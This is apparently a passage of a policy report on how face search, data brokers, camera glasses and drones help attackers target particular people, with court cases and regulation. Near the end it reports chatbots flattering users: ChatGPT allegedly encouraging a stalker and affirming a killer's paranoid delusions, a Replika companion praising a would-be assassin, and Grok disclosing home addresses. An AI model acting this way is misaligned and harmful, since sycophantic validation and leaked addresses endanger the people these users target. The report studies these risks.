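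Distance also limits face recognition. Hom and colleagues found that software could recognise cooperative subjects photographed with long lenses at 300 metres, even through air turbulence, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Part of their test used cameras on poles and drones, whose steep downward view makes faces harder to match.

Poor pictures mainly cause missed matches. According to NIST, false matches are common even with good pictures, because they depend largely on how well the network separates people who look alike. An attacker with a sharp photograph can therefore still misidentify the person in it.

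### How false matches grow with the gallery

A search compares one face with every face in the gallery, so even a very rare error becomes likely when the gallery is large. If f is the chance that two different people match in a single comparison, and N is the number of faces in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

when the comparisons are independent. The expected number of false matches is N × f. With one false match per million comparisons and a gallery of a million faces, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. (The chance that none of the million comparisons goes wrong is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%.)

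The best software can produce far fewer than one false match per million comparisons if its users accept more missed matches. Grother and colleagues ran tests on 12 million mugshots and calculated a rate of about one false match in five billion comparisons at a strict threshold. The table applies both rates to galleries of different sizes. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said that Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, had more than 30 billion photographs.

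| Faces in the gallery | Chance of a false match at one per million | Chance of a false match at one per five billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.02% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 30 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These figures are rough. Some search programs adjust their scores to the gallery, and NIST reports that the false positive rate of these programs stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The rate of one in five billion also comes from posed photographs and may not hold for pictures from the web.

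The number of false matches grows with the number of searches as well as the size of the gallery. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks every visitor against photographs of 500 known cheats, with one false match per million comparisons. Each search has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, but with 10,000 visitors a day, the casino can expect to stop five innocent people daily. False matches would accumulate in the same way for glasses that ran a search on every passer-by.

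### What happens to the wrong person

In the example with a gallery of a million, a search that finds the person the attacker wants also returns, on average, one person who has nothing to do with the attacker.

When face recognition identifies the wrong person, that person will usually look like the right one. NIST found that false matches between people of different sexes or from different parts of the world were generally at least ten times rarer than false matches within the same group. Comparing the two photographs again may therefore not reveal the mistake.

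The risk of a false match also varies by demographic group. For one algorithm, at a single threshold, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned another East Asian woman. The equivalent figure for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300. The gap arose partly because the gallery held more than five times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men. But across many algorithms, NIST has found higher false match rates for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old, with some exceptions.

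Organisations have acted on false matches even though they have far more to lose than a stalker does. In 2020 Detroit police arrested a man at his home, in front of his family, after a face search wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to footage of a shoplifter. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face search alone. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches, and the FTC said these led staff to follow customers around shops and accuse them of theft.

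The man in Detroit could at least find out why the police had come and take them to court. When a private searcher identifies the wrong person, that person gets no notice of the search and may first learn of it from a threat or a visit. The searcher may also publish the name, and other people can then act on it without having seen either photograph.

### Face search open to the public

In 2016 a Russian company launched FindFace, the first popular face search, which matched photographs to profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Within weeks, people on an online forum were using it to harass women who had appeared in pornography, identifying them and sending the pictures to their relatives and friends. The company later closed the public service and concentrated on selling to governments and businesses.

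Clearview AI collected its photographs from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. The New York Times brought the company to wide attention in January 2020, and reported two months later that investors and their friends also had access. One wealthy businessman used it to identify a man he saw having dinner with his daughter. The company now sells mainly to police and other government agencies, which keeps out most would-be attackers but not a police officer with a private motive. In 2024 an officer in Indiana resigned after his department found that he had used Clearview for personal searches and disguised them as casework.

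PimEyes is a face search engine open to anyone who pays, and in 2022 a subscription cost about $30 a month. A user uploads a photograph and gets back other pictures that the software matches to the same person, with links to the websites where they appear. PimEyes does not return a name, but the linked pages often include one. The New York Times tested it in 2022 on about a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent. PimEyes found pictures of all of them, including some they had never seen and some in which they wore sunglasses or a mask.

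That test was small, and journalists appear online more than most people. NIST charts false matches for Clearview's algorithm but not for PimEyes's, so the published error rates are weak evidence of how accurate a PimEyes customer's results will be.

The British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the UK's data protection regulator about PimEyes in 2022, arguing that the service made stalking easier. The company says people should use it to search for themselves, or for others who have agreed. At the time of the complaint, it relied largely on users to follow that rule. In 2023 it said it had begun blocking searches for children's faces.

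Complaints like these show what the service makes possible but not how often stalkers use it, because stalkers have no reason to mention a face search and victims have no way to detect one. In a better-documented public case, described by the news site 404 Media in 2023, a TikTok account with tens of thousands of followers used face recognition to name ordinary people who had appeared in other users' videos. The person running the account did this for entertainment, and some of the people it named had only appeared in the background.

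### Camera glasses and Meta's NameTag

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students showed how easily a stranger in the street can be identified. They connected a pair of Meta's camera glasses, which anyone can buy, to existing services. A phone displayed the names of people they looked at and, for some, a home address, a telephone number or the names of relatives. The addresses came from data brokers. In their video the students approached strangers and talked to them as if they had met before. They did not release the software, and they published advice on how people could remove themselves from the services involved.

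A video shows the attempts that worked, so it is poor evidence of how often such a system succeeds. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the students' method would have worked with a photograph from any camera. Both points are correct, and the glasses added little to the accuracy of the search. But they make it easier to take the photograph unnoticed, and they shorten the time between seeing someone and knowing their name to perhaps a minute or two. People have also found ways to disable the light that shows when the glasses are recording (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*).

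A stranger who photographs someone in the street is already close enough to reach them. Knowing the person's name lets the stranger find out where they work or live and return at a better time. For most of history, a stranger who lost sight of someone in a crowd usually could not find them again.

Meta has also considered building face recognition into the glasses. In 2021 it closed Facebook's face recognition system and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. In June 2026 WIRED reported that the glasses' phone app contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, apparently designed to identify people in the camera's view. Horne reports that Meta had added core parts of it as early as January, that the feature did not appear to be switched on, and that the company said it was still only exploring the technology.

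*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that WIRED found the code on about 50 million phones and that Meta removed it a day after WIRED's report. Meta had said that the feature "does not exist". The code was on customers' phones, though Meta may have meant that it had not launched the feature. Meta could still put the code back.

The risk from such a feature would depend on whose faces it could recognise. Glasses that recognised only the wearer's contacts would help people who forget faces or cannot see them well, and would not help a stalker identify a stranger. If the glasses searched every public profile, millions of people would have roughly the capability that the Harvard students built for themselves.

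### Laws on face data

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means automatically copying faces from the internet or security camera footage without selecting particular people. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is aimed at people who build these databases and does little to stop someone from running a single search in an existing one.

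European regulators had already fined Clearview €90.5 million under general data protection law, not counting further penalties for non-compliance. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would look into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

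Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back. The three years of litigation were mostly about whether British law applied to the company at all. EU regulators face a similar difficulty with PimEyes, which has moved its registration out of the EU.

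Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has had more effect. It requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect a person's face template, and it lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under this law. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a separate group of plaintiffs received a claim to 23% of Clearview's value because the company could not afford to pay in cash.

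The 2022 settlement probably did more to limit targeting than all the European fines, since it closed the largest known face database to private buyers in the United States. It worked because Clearview is an American company with investors and assets that an American court can reach. An Illinois resident whose face is in the gallery of a company registered on the other side of the world has the same rights but would struggle to enforce them. These laws also do nothing to recall software that people already have. Developers have published capable face recognition networks that anyone can download, although a lone actor who uses one still has to assemble a gallery.

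### The case for face search

Face search also helps victims. Someone whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of them often does not know which websites carry the pictures, and the pages may not mention their name. Searching for their own face can find the pictures so that they can ask for their removal. It can also find fake dating profiles that use their photographs. Police have used Clearview to identify children in abuse images when other methods had failed, and someone being followed by a stranger might reasonably want to know who the stranger is.

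An attacker can run the same search, however. In 2022 a woman told CNN that PimEyes had found explicit pictures of her from an episode of sexual coercion years earlier, which she had not known were online. Anyone else with a photograph of her could have found them the same way.

A rule that people may search only for themselves would preserve most of the benefit to victims. A service could require a live picture from the user's camera and compare it with the photograph being searched. This check compares only two faces, so its errors do not multiply with the size of the gallery. A determined user could try to cheat it with a recording or a mask, but most of the casual searches that worry campaigners would fail. But people with a good reason to identify somebody else, such as a victim trying to name a stalker, would have to go through the police.

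Some tools help victims without using face recognition. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own device, and participating platforms block copies of the picture. The picture never leaves the device, and the service gives an attacker nothing to search. But it works only for pictures the victim has, and only on platforms that have joined.

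## Commercial drones and automated aiming

An attacker who knows who somebody is and where they live must still get within reach of them. In the worked example, this was a separate condition, r, which bodyguards, fences and security checks are meant to keep low. A small drone can fly over all of these while its pilot stays somewhere else.

Public debate tends to conflate three ways an attacker might use a drone. A pilot can watch a person or place through the drone's camera, or steer the drone to a target with a weapon attached. Software could also recognise a chosen person through the camera and pursue them without a pilot. Lone actors and small groups have used drones to watch, and some have tried to kill with drones they steered themselves. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which one of them used a drone that recognised and pursued a chosen person.

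### Watching a target from the air

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding him and two other people and killing a fourth. Earlier that day the gunman had flown a consumer drone over the rally ground for about 11 minutes, according to Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO concluded that the flight helped him position himself for a clear shot, Fortune (2026) reported. Other official accounts differ slightly. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general timed the flight at more than eight minutes, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee placed the drone 200 yards from the site.

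AI had no known part in this. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the aircraft followed a preset route, which means it flew from one map position to the next without recognising anything below it. It's also hard to say how much the flight helped the gunman. He had visited the site in person the week before, and the Senate committee found that he used a rangefinder there less than an hour before Trump began to speak. He might well have chosen the same position without the drone.

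The Secret Service had counter-drone equipment at the rally, but it was out of order while the gunman was flying a drone. The inspector general called this a missed chance to find him and prevent the attack, according to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*.

There had been warnings before the Butler shooting. GAO's *Secret Service* (2026) covers 83 security incidents between 2015 and 2025. The Secret Service updated its protection policies after 25 of them. In December 2015 a civilian's drone touched President Obama's motorcade in Hawaii, and in May 2016 somebody flew one about 60 metres above a crowd at a rally for Bernie Sanders, who was running for president. Neither incident led to a policy on civilian drones, and the Secret Service kept no record of why. GAO says better records might have shown a pattern sooner, but does not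 claim they would have prevented the shooting.

The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 also surveyed his targets with a drone beforehand, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He meant to kill whoever was there, so his attack falls outside this report's definition of targeting, but he used the drone for the same purpose as in Butler.

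A stalker can use a drone's camera to see over a garden fence or into an upstairs window. But a small drone is audible at close range and can fly for well under an hour, so it allows only a brief look.

### Weapons steered by a pilot

The best-known cases of drones used as weapons against a named person are two attempts to kill heads of government. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives went off near Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, as he spoke at an outdoor military parade. He was unhurt, but several soldiers were injured. Paterson and Khalil link the attack to defectors from the Venezuelan military. In November 2021, explosive drones struck the residence of Mustafa al-Kadhimi, then prime minister of Iraq, who also survived. Paterson and Khalil attribute that attack to Iraqi insurgents and note that the drones bypassed the guards on the ground.

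In both cases the attackers knew where the target would be, from a public event or a known residence, so they didn't need facial recognition software, and neither attack is known to have used it. The people responsible also seem to have had military experience or the support of an armed organisation. An armed organisation was also behind a 2021 killing listed by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, in which a drone unit of the Taliban, who by then had an army, assassinated an Uzbek warlord in Afghanistan.

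There is less evidence about lone actors and small groups. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested two men in Antwerp, aged 18 and 23, over an alleged jihadist plot against politicians, including the prime minister, Bart De Wever. Prosecutors said that searches had found a 3D printer and a device resembling a homemade bomb. They also cited "indications" that the suspects meant to build a drone to carry a load, as Camino Gonzalez reported in *Belgium PM was target of foiled jihadi attack plot* (2025), but they did not say that the men had one. A defence lawyer told the appeal court that the printer could not produce a drone or a weapon and that the alleged plan was "technically impossible", according to The Brussels Times. Judges had already kept both men in custody, but that ruling did not establish that the plan would have worked.

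An American case from 2019 is closer to domestic abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Philadelphia charged a man who was under a court order not to harass, stalk or threaten an intimate partner. He allegedly had ten firearms, seven homemade bombs and a consumer drone. He was charged with flying the drone without registering it, and the indictment does not accuse him of attacking anyone with it. Still, the case shows that someone a court already considers dangerous to a partner can own all of these things at once.

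### Attacks by criminal groups in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has the clearest recent reports of drones used against individuals away from a battlefield. On 11 December 2025, at about four in the morning, a drone hit a private house in the west of the country, damaging the roof and several rooms but injuring nobody. Police opened an attempted murder case, according to Pryamyi's *An unknown drone hit a house in the Lviv region*. The head of the national police, Ivan Vyhivskyi, later included the attack among the first serious crimes committed with drones outside the fighting. In Korabelov.info's *Drones could become weapons for criminals away from the front*, he also warns that trained soldiers who cannot find work after the war may turn to crime. But the police have not said publicly who sent the drone or why, so a criminal group may not have been responsible.

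In June 2026 police in Kyiv arrested a 38-year-old man with a record of property crime. They said Russia had recruited him to kill a Ukrainian military intelligence official with a drone, promising him $100,000 and paying $10,000 of it in advance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine foils Russian plot to assassinate intelligence official with FPV drone* (2026). FPV, or first-person view, means the pilot steers by live video from the drone. Because a state was allegedly behind the plot, it is weak evidence of what one person could do unaided. It does suggest that the planner of such a killing can hire someone outside the military to carry it out.

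Criminal and guerrilla groups in Latin America use explosive drones far more often, though seldom against a named person. Colombia recorded 358 attacks with explosive drones between January and November 2026. Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) reports that attacks between 7 August and 11 November were up 140% on the same weeks of 2025. Most of the attacks that made international news hit police or army positions. 24 Horas' *Atacan con drones una alcaldía en el centro de Colombia* (2026) reports that attackers used drones and gunfire against a mayor's office in central Colombia in August. The target may have been the mayor, but it could equally have been the local government.

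Mexican cartels began using explosives more heavily about five years ago and have dropped them from drones on security forces and rival groups, according to ABC News' *Why Mexican cartels are increasingly using car bombs and other explosives* (2026). C-UAS Hub, a trade site about counter-drone equipment, writes that cartels also use drones to assassinate members of rival cartels, but gives no examples. It does describe an earlier case in Israel, where police suspected that a drone was carrying an explosive, investigated, and arrested several men who had meant to kill a member of another gang.

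None of these accounts mentions software that chose or recognised the victim. They also suggest that drones and search tools help different attackers. Anybody with a gun could already reach an unguarded person at a known address. A drone raises r mostly for well-guarded people, such as presidents and gang leaders, who are usually easy to find.

A pilot standing at a distance may also expect to escape, which could raise a, the share of people with the intent who decide to act. The prospect of escape would matter less to those attackers in the Secret Service's study who wanted to die or be locked up. Nobody has measured the effect.

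### Recognising and pursuing a particular person

Many consumer drones can keep a camera on a person the pilot has selected on a screen, for example to film a cyclist. The software follows a moving shape and does not identify the person. Recognising a named person takes face recognition, which is much harder to do from the air.

Armed forces are interested in putting face recognition on drones. In 2023 Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* reported on an $800,000 contract to combine a company's face recognition software with US Air Force drones. American intelligence agencies were also paying universities to study how to recognise people from far away and from above. The article also repeats a claim that drones with face recognition had been used in Libya's civil war. The 2021 United Nations report behind this claim described weapons that could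 attack without a link to an operator, but it did not show that any of them had picked out a particular person.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) report in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* that some states already own drones that use face recognition to acquire targets, but that armed forces do not appear to have used it widely to select whom to attack. They expect this to change soon, and they expect armies to weigh a face match alongside evidence from informants, intercepted calls and earlier surveillance. A lone actor would have little evidence besides the match.

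Distance is the main technical obstacle. The width of a face in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a face 80 pixels wide at 10 metres is 8 pixels wide at 100 metres, with a hundredth as many pixels in all. A longer lens restores the detail but narrows the view, which makes the person harder to find and keep in the frame. It also increases the blur caused by the aircraft's vibration.

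Height also makes faces harder to recognise, because a camera looking steeply down captures hair, hats and foreheads, while the photographs it has to match were mostly taken from the front. The software that recognised people at 300 metres in NIST's tests relied on long lenses and cooperative subjects. A drone could get a better picture by flying low and close, but the people below would probably hear it.

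The absence of confirmed cases is good evidence that such attacks have not succeeded, because a successful one would leave wreckage and, in many countries, prompt a thorough investigation. It is weaker evidence that nobody has experimented, because a drone that recognised nobody and flew home would leave no trace.

### How much accuracy an attacker needs

Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that these discussions set too high a standard of accuracy. He writes that states hold back because a weapon that selects its own targets may hit the wrong ones, waste an expensive system and bring political and moral disgrace on whoever used it. Terrorist groups attack poorly protected places, have often accepted crude weapons and care less about who dies. Software that merely sorted people by a visible characteristic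 would be useless to most armies but sufficient for these groups, and freely available models may soon be able to do this on a small device. Fishman expects such attacks within a few years. He discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

The argument is persuasive for attacks on a category of people, but it does not apply as easily to attacks on a chosen victim. Someone who wants to kill a particular judge has failed if the weapon hits another person. Rosenzweig and Pacholska make the same distinction in war. A mistaken identity may make no difference when soldiers attack anonymous enemy fighters because of their status, but in a targeted killing it means attacking the wrong person.

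Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a camera passes over 500 people, one of whom is the target. The software recognises the target with probability t and wrongly matches each of the other 499 people with probability f. The share of its alerts that point at the right person is then about

t / (t + 499f)

| False match rate per person (f) | Alerts that are right if the software recognises the target 80% of the time | Alerts that are right if it recognises the target 30% of the time |
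|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 86% |

This table matters only to an attacker seeking a specific person. A system that is right 99% of the time about each passer-by still picks the wrong person in most of its alerts, and if the target is absent, every alert is wrong. The best software can be set far more strictly than the bottom row, but at such a setting it would miss the target nearly every time when faces are small, blurred and seen from above.

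An attacker's tolerance for mistakes could still endanger chosen people in at least two ways. Some attackers don't mind killing bystanders as long as the target dies too, so they need to know only which building or vehicle the person is in. The attack on al-Kadhimi's residence required no more than that. Others, like many in the Secret Service's study, are flexible about the target, and someone with a grievance against judges in general might accept any judge.

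Analysts also disagree about how much skill is needed. Paterson and Khalil consider autonomous navigation hard for domestic extremists to achieve because it requires advanced programming, test facilities and specialist knowledge. Fishman answers, in effect, that AI coding tools are enabling people who are not engineers to build things. Fishman is probably right about programming, where the barrier is already much lower than when the essay was drafted in late 2024. However, coding tools do not improve the light, the angle or the number of pixels on a face, and they do not replace flight testing, which takes time and is hard to hide.

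### Rules that identify drones and keep them away

Drones with remote identification broadcast an identity number, their position and usually the pilot's position, so that police with a receiver can find the pilot. American regulators have enforced a remote identification requirement since March 2024, and the EU has required it on most new drones since January 2024. Britain introduced it for new classes of drone in January 2026 and plans to extend it to most older ones in 2028.

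Regulators also restrict where drones may fly. Some manufacturers used to enforce these restrictions with geofencing, software that stops a drone from taking off or flying in a prohibited area. DJI, a Chinese company with about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace its hard limits with warnings users can ignore, according to Paterson and Khalil. A month later the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on a list that bars its new products from the American market. The ban does not apply in other countries or to DJI drones that Americans already own.

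Both kinds of rule depend on cooperation from the manufacturer or the user. Paterson and Khalil note that people can disable the built-in features, and a fine for illegal flying will not deter someone preparing a murder. The rules help police more than they deter attackers. If nobody may fly near a stadium, officers can treat any drone there as a problem without guessing the pilot's intentions. FedScoop reports that American authorities seized more than 600 drones from restricted airspace around matches during the 2026 World Cup. Probably very few of the pilots meant any harm. DroneXL objects that the restrictions also grounded licensed pilots who had done nothing wrong.

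### Detecting and stopping a drone

Finding a drone in time is difficult even for specialists. Radio receivers and radar each miss some types of drone, so Paterson and Khalil conclude that a well-protected site needs several systems working together, each of which costs money to buy, maintain and staff.

At the Butler rally, the counter-drone system failed because of a broken network cable, and the fault took hours to resolve. The system's only operator was inexperienced, had received about 20 minutes of informal training, and had not tested the equipment the day before, although agency policy required it. Help came slowly because the manufacturer had few staff working that weekend. The protective team had twice asked for another operator beforehand. The agency refused the first request and did not answer the second. It has since set up a procedure for escalating such requests.

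Police also need legal authority to interfere with a drone, because jamming its signals or shooting it down would normally be a crime. In the United States, only a few federal departments had that authority until December 2025, when Congress passed the Safer Skies Act, which also allows state and local police to protect certain sites. In Britain, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a pilot to land and search people for drones.

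The EU sets common standards for drones but leaves the power to stop them to member states, whose laws differ. Paterson and Khalil reported in March 2026 that Germany was preparing to let its armed forces bring down drones over critical infrastructure and was drafting new powers for its police. They say a planned EU-wide detection network has stalled, and doubt that it would work against drones launched from inside Europe, because it is mainly meant to stop Russian ones.

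Stopping a drone can also hurt people nearby. In November 2026, explosive drones attacked a police headquarters in the Colombian city of Cúcuta. Some got through and did minor damage. The police department's jamming equipment reportedly made others miss and fall on surrounding homes, damaging more than 60, according to Alsema (2026), in *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack*. The jamming may have saved police officers, but Alsema counts three people injured, a couple and their baby, while ABC News' *Drone attack on Colombian police base injures civilians and damages homes* (2026) reports two.

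### Why an event is easier to protect than a home

Because an event has a set date, boundary and organiser, police can close the airspace for an afternoon, bring in equipment and operators, and treat every drone as an intruder. These measures can still fail, as they did in Butler.

Monitoring a home around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, about 1,100 times as many as an eight-hour event. Keeping one operator on duty for all of those hours would take roughly five full-time staff. Each system covers only a small area, so a person who travels to work would need another one there. Governments can do this for a president, but not for every judge who receives a threat, let alone every victim of stalking.

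A drone over a residential street is also a weaker sign of danger. Neighbours fly drones for fun and estate agents use them to photograph houses, so nearly every alarm would be false. Residents have hardly any legal ways to respond. In the United States, federal law prohibits private jammers and treats shooting at a drone much like shooting at any other aircraft. A resident who suspects somebody is watching them can record what they see and call the police, who may be able to trace the pilot if the drone is broadcasting remote identification.

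Police arrests, rather than counter-drone equipment, stopped the alleged plots in Antwerp and Kyiv and the Israeli gang's plan before an attack. The arrests followed home searches in Antwerp and an undercover operation in Israel. This kind of policing can protect people at home as well as at events, and it works the same way whether the weapon is a drone or a gun.

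## Documented cases and the part technology played

Outside wars and organised crime, drones account for very few attacks on specific people. Attackers usually go to a home or workplace themselves, or send messages. Some attackers who reach court have used people-search sites, chatbots or image generators, and headlines about these cases tend to lead with the software. How much the software mattered depends on what the attacker would have done without it.

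### Grading the part a tool played

A four-grade scale makes the cases comparable. It covers automated searching, face search, chatbots and other AI tools, but leaves out phones, email and satellite navigation, which appear in nearly every modern case.

- Technology is absent if the public record describes no such tool.
- It is present but not needed if the attacker used a tool but would very probably have done the same things without it.
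- It is helpful if it made the attack quicker, easier or more harmful, but the attacker had another realistic way to proceed.
- It is necessary if the attack would probably not have happened without it, or would have fallen on somebody else.

A tool can receive one grade for finding the victim and another for something else, such as encouraging the attacker. The last grade on the scale is hard to meet, but the detective agency that sold Rebecca Schaeffer's address in 1989 would have met it had it been software, because her killer had tried and failed to find several other celebrities.

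Court papers and official statements are the best evidence, although prosecutors write them to prove an offence, not to explain it. American federal stalking law generally applies only if the offender crosses a state line or uses the mail, the internet or another interstate channel, so federal prosecutors often have to mention technology to bring a case. The list of technology in the Department of Justice's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* (satellite navigation, "interstate wires", the internet) meets that requirement but reveals little about why the attacker succeeded. If court papers don't mention technology, the offender may still have used it, because a prosecutor who can prove that a man waited outside a woman's house does not have to show how he learned the address.

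### The Minnesota shootings

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, a man dressed as a police officer drove to the homes of four Minnesota legislators. According to the Department of Justice's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025), he first shot a state senator and the senator's wife, who both survived. He then went to the homes of two other legislators, where he made contact with nobody, before killing a former speaker of the state House of Representatives and her husband. Local police who had heard about the first shooting went to check on the former speaker and saw him standing at her front door when they arrived.

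Vance Boelter pleaded guilty to all six federal charges a year later. A judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years (PBS, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*, 2026). County prosecutors then still planned to pursue separate state charges (ABC News, *Vance Boelter faces federal sentencing for Minnesota lawmaker shootings*, 2026).

Police found notebooks in Boelter's car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, often with home addresses. According to an FBI affidavit supporting the charges, one notebook listed eleven people-search sites, which are data brokers that publish or sell home addresses, telephone numbers and the names of relatives. The Minnesota Star Tribune wrote soon afterwards that it was unclear whether he had searched the sites. A year later, he admitted in court that he had found the legislators' home addresses on people-finder websites,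 as MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026) reported.

The websites helped him but were probably not necessary. He had planned the attacks for months, and prosecutors said he had also watched homes in person, according to PBS's *Minnesota shooting suspect had a list of dozens of potential Democratic targets*. He wrote in his notes that most American property records are public, The Record reported, so he knew of at least one other way to get an address.

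The sites probably helped him mainly by letting him look up so many people. Amy Boyer's killer paid $30 for a home address in 1999. At that price, 45 addresses would have cost $1,350, and a broker would have had 45 chances to become suspicious. The Star Tribune describes the modern sites as free or available for a small fee. An attacker with a long list can also go to another target when one visit fails, as this man did twice in one night.

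None of this required AI. People-search sites had offered the same service for many years before chatbots appeared, and the Justice Department did not mention AI in its statement on the guilty plea. Having the addresses was not enough to reach the victims. Prosecutors said nobody was home at two of the four houses, and the attacker admitted wearing the police disguise so that his victims would open their doors. In the terms of the worked example, the websites raised l (finding the target) and the disguise raised r (getting within reach).

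### A stalker who consulted ChatGPT

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced a 14-count indictment against a 31-year-old man who had consulted a chatbot, according to the Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). Police had arrested him the month before. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

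The Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) describes how a man harassed 11 women from five states between May and November 2025. Several of them worked at gyms or fitness studios. He turned up uninvited at the women's homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their pictures, names and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. He also violated the court protection orders that two of them had obtained. When gyms banned him or somebody reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another city.

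He met most of the women at gyms, so he did not need a tool to identify them. He may have needed one to find a person he threatened on his podcast. He told this person, who had apparently sent him a hostile message, to pray that he did not find them, which suggests he did not know who or where they were. Tools that identify the people behind anonymous accounts would matter much more to critics like this one than to the women he had already met.

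National coverage focused on ChatGPT. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* reports that the defendant called the chatbot his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast. He said ChatGPT told him that hostile attention proved his relevance and could earn him money, and that God's plan was for him to build a platform. He said it also told him to keep messaging women and to visit places where he might meet a future wife.

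In a case like this, a chatbot can supply information, such as where a particular person lives, and it can encourage a fixation by agreeing with whatever the user already believes. Reporters have got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to give out home addresses, but nothing in the Justice Department's account of the guilty plea suggests that ChatGPT located any of the 11 women. ChatGPT's advice to look for a wife in "athletic communities" directed the defendant to places he was already visiting.

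The more serious possibility is that the chatbot encouraged the defendant, but the evidence for this is second-hand. The chatbot quotations in the indictment come from the defendant's retelling. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* also presents the encouragement as his claim. By March 2026 the Justice Department was using firmer wording, writing that the indictment detailed how he "relied on advice" from a chatbot.

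His retelling deserves some weight because he was not making excuses at the time. TribLive pointed out that prosecutors had raised the subject before the defence had made any argument. But he was also performing for an audience, so he was likely to repeat the flattering replies and leave out any that urged him to stop. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not a defendant, and nobody in the case has accused it of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw.

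Gyms in Pittsburgh began banning him in the summer of 2024 for harassing women, almost a year before the conduct he was charged with. Court Watch does not date his conversations with ChatGPT, so they may have started before the bans or long after them. On this evidence, he did not need the chatbot to harass women, though it may have made him more persistent or more confident. Reading the full conversations would be the best way to tell.

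### Evidence that chatbots feed a fixation

The chatbot's messages are better documented in two other cases. On Christmas Day 2021 a 19-year-old man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on Replika, an app that simulates friends and partners. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But he had already applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The judge who sentenced him to nine years in 2023 found that he had had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. His wish to kill the Queen therefore came before the conversations, though they may have strengthened it.

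In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, with whom he lived, and then himself. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT supported his belief that people were spying on him and trying to poison him, and treated his mother as a possible culprit. Her estate sued OpenAI that December. The evidence is stronger than in the Pittsburgh case because the chatbot's replies are public and concern the person he killed. He also had a long history of psychological trouble and contact with the police. The conversations show that the chatbot agreed with his delusions, but not whether he would have become violent without it.

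*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who received agreeable answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the agreeable model more.

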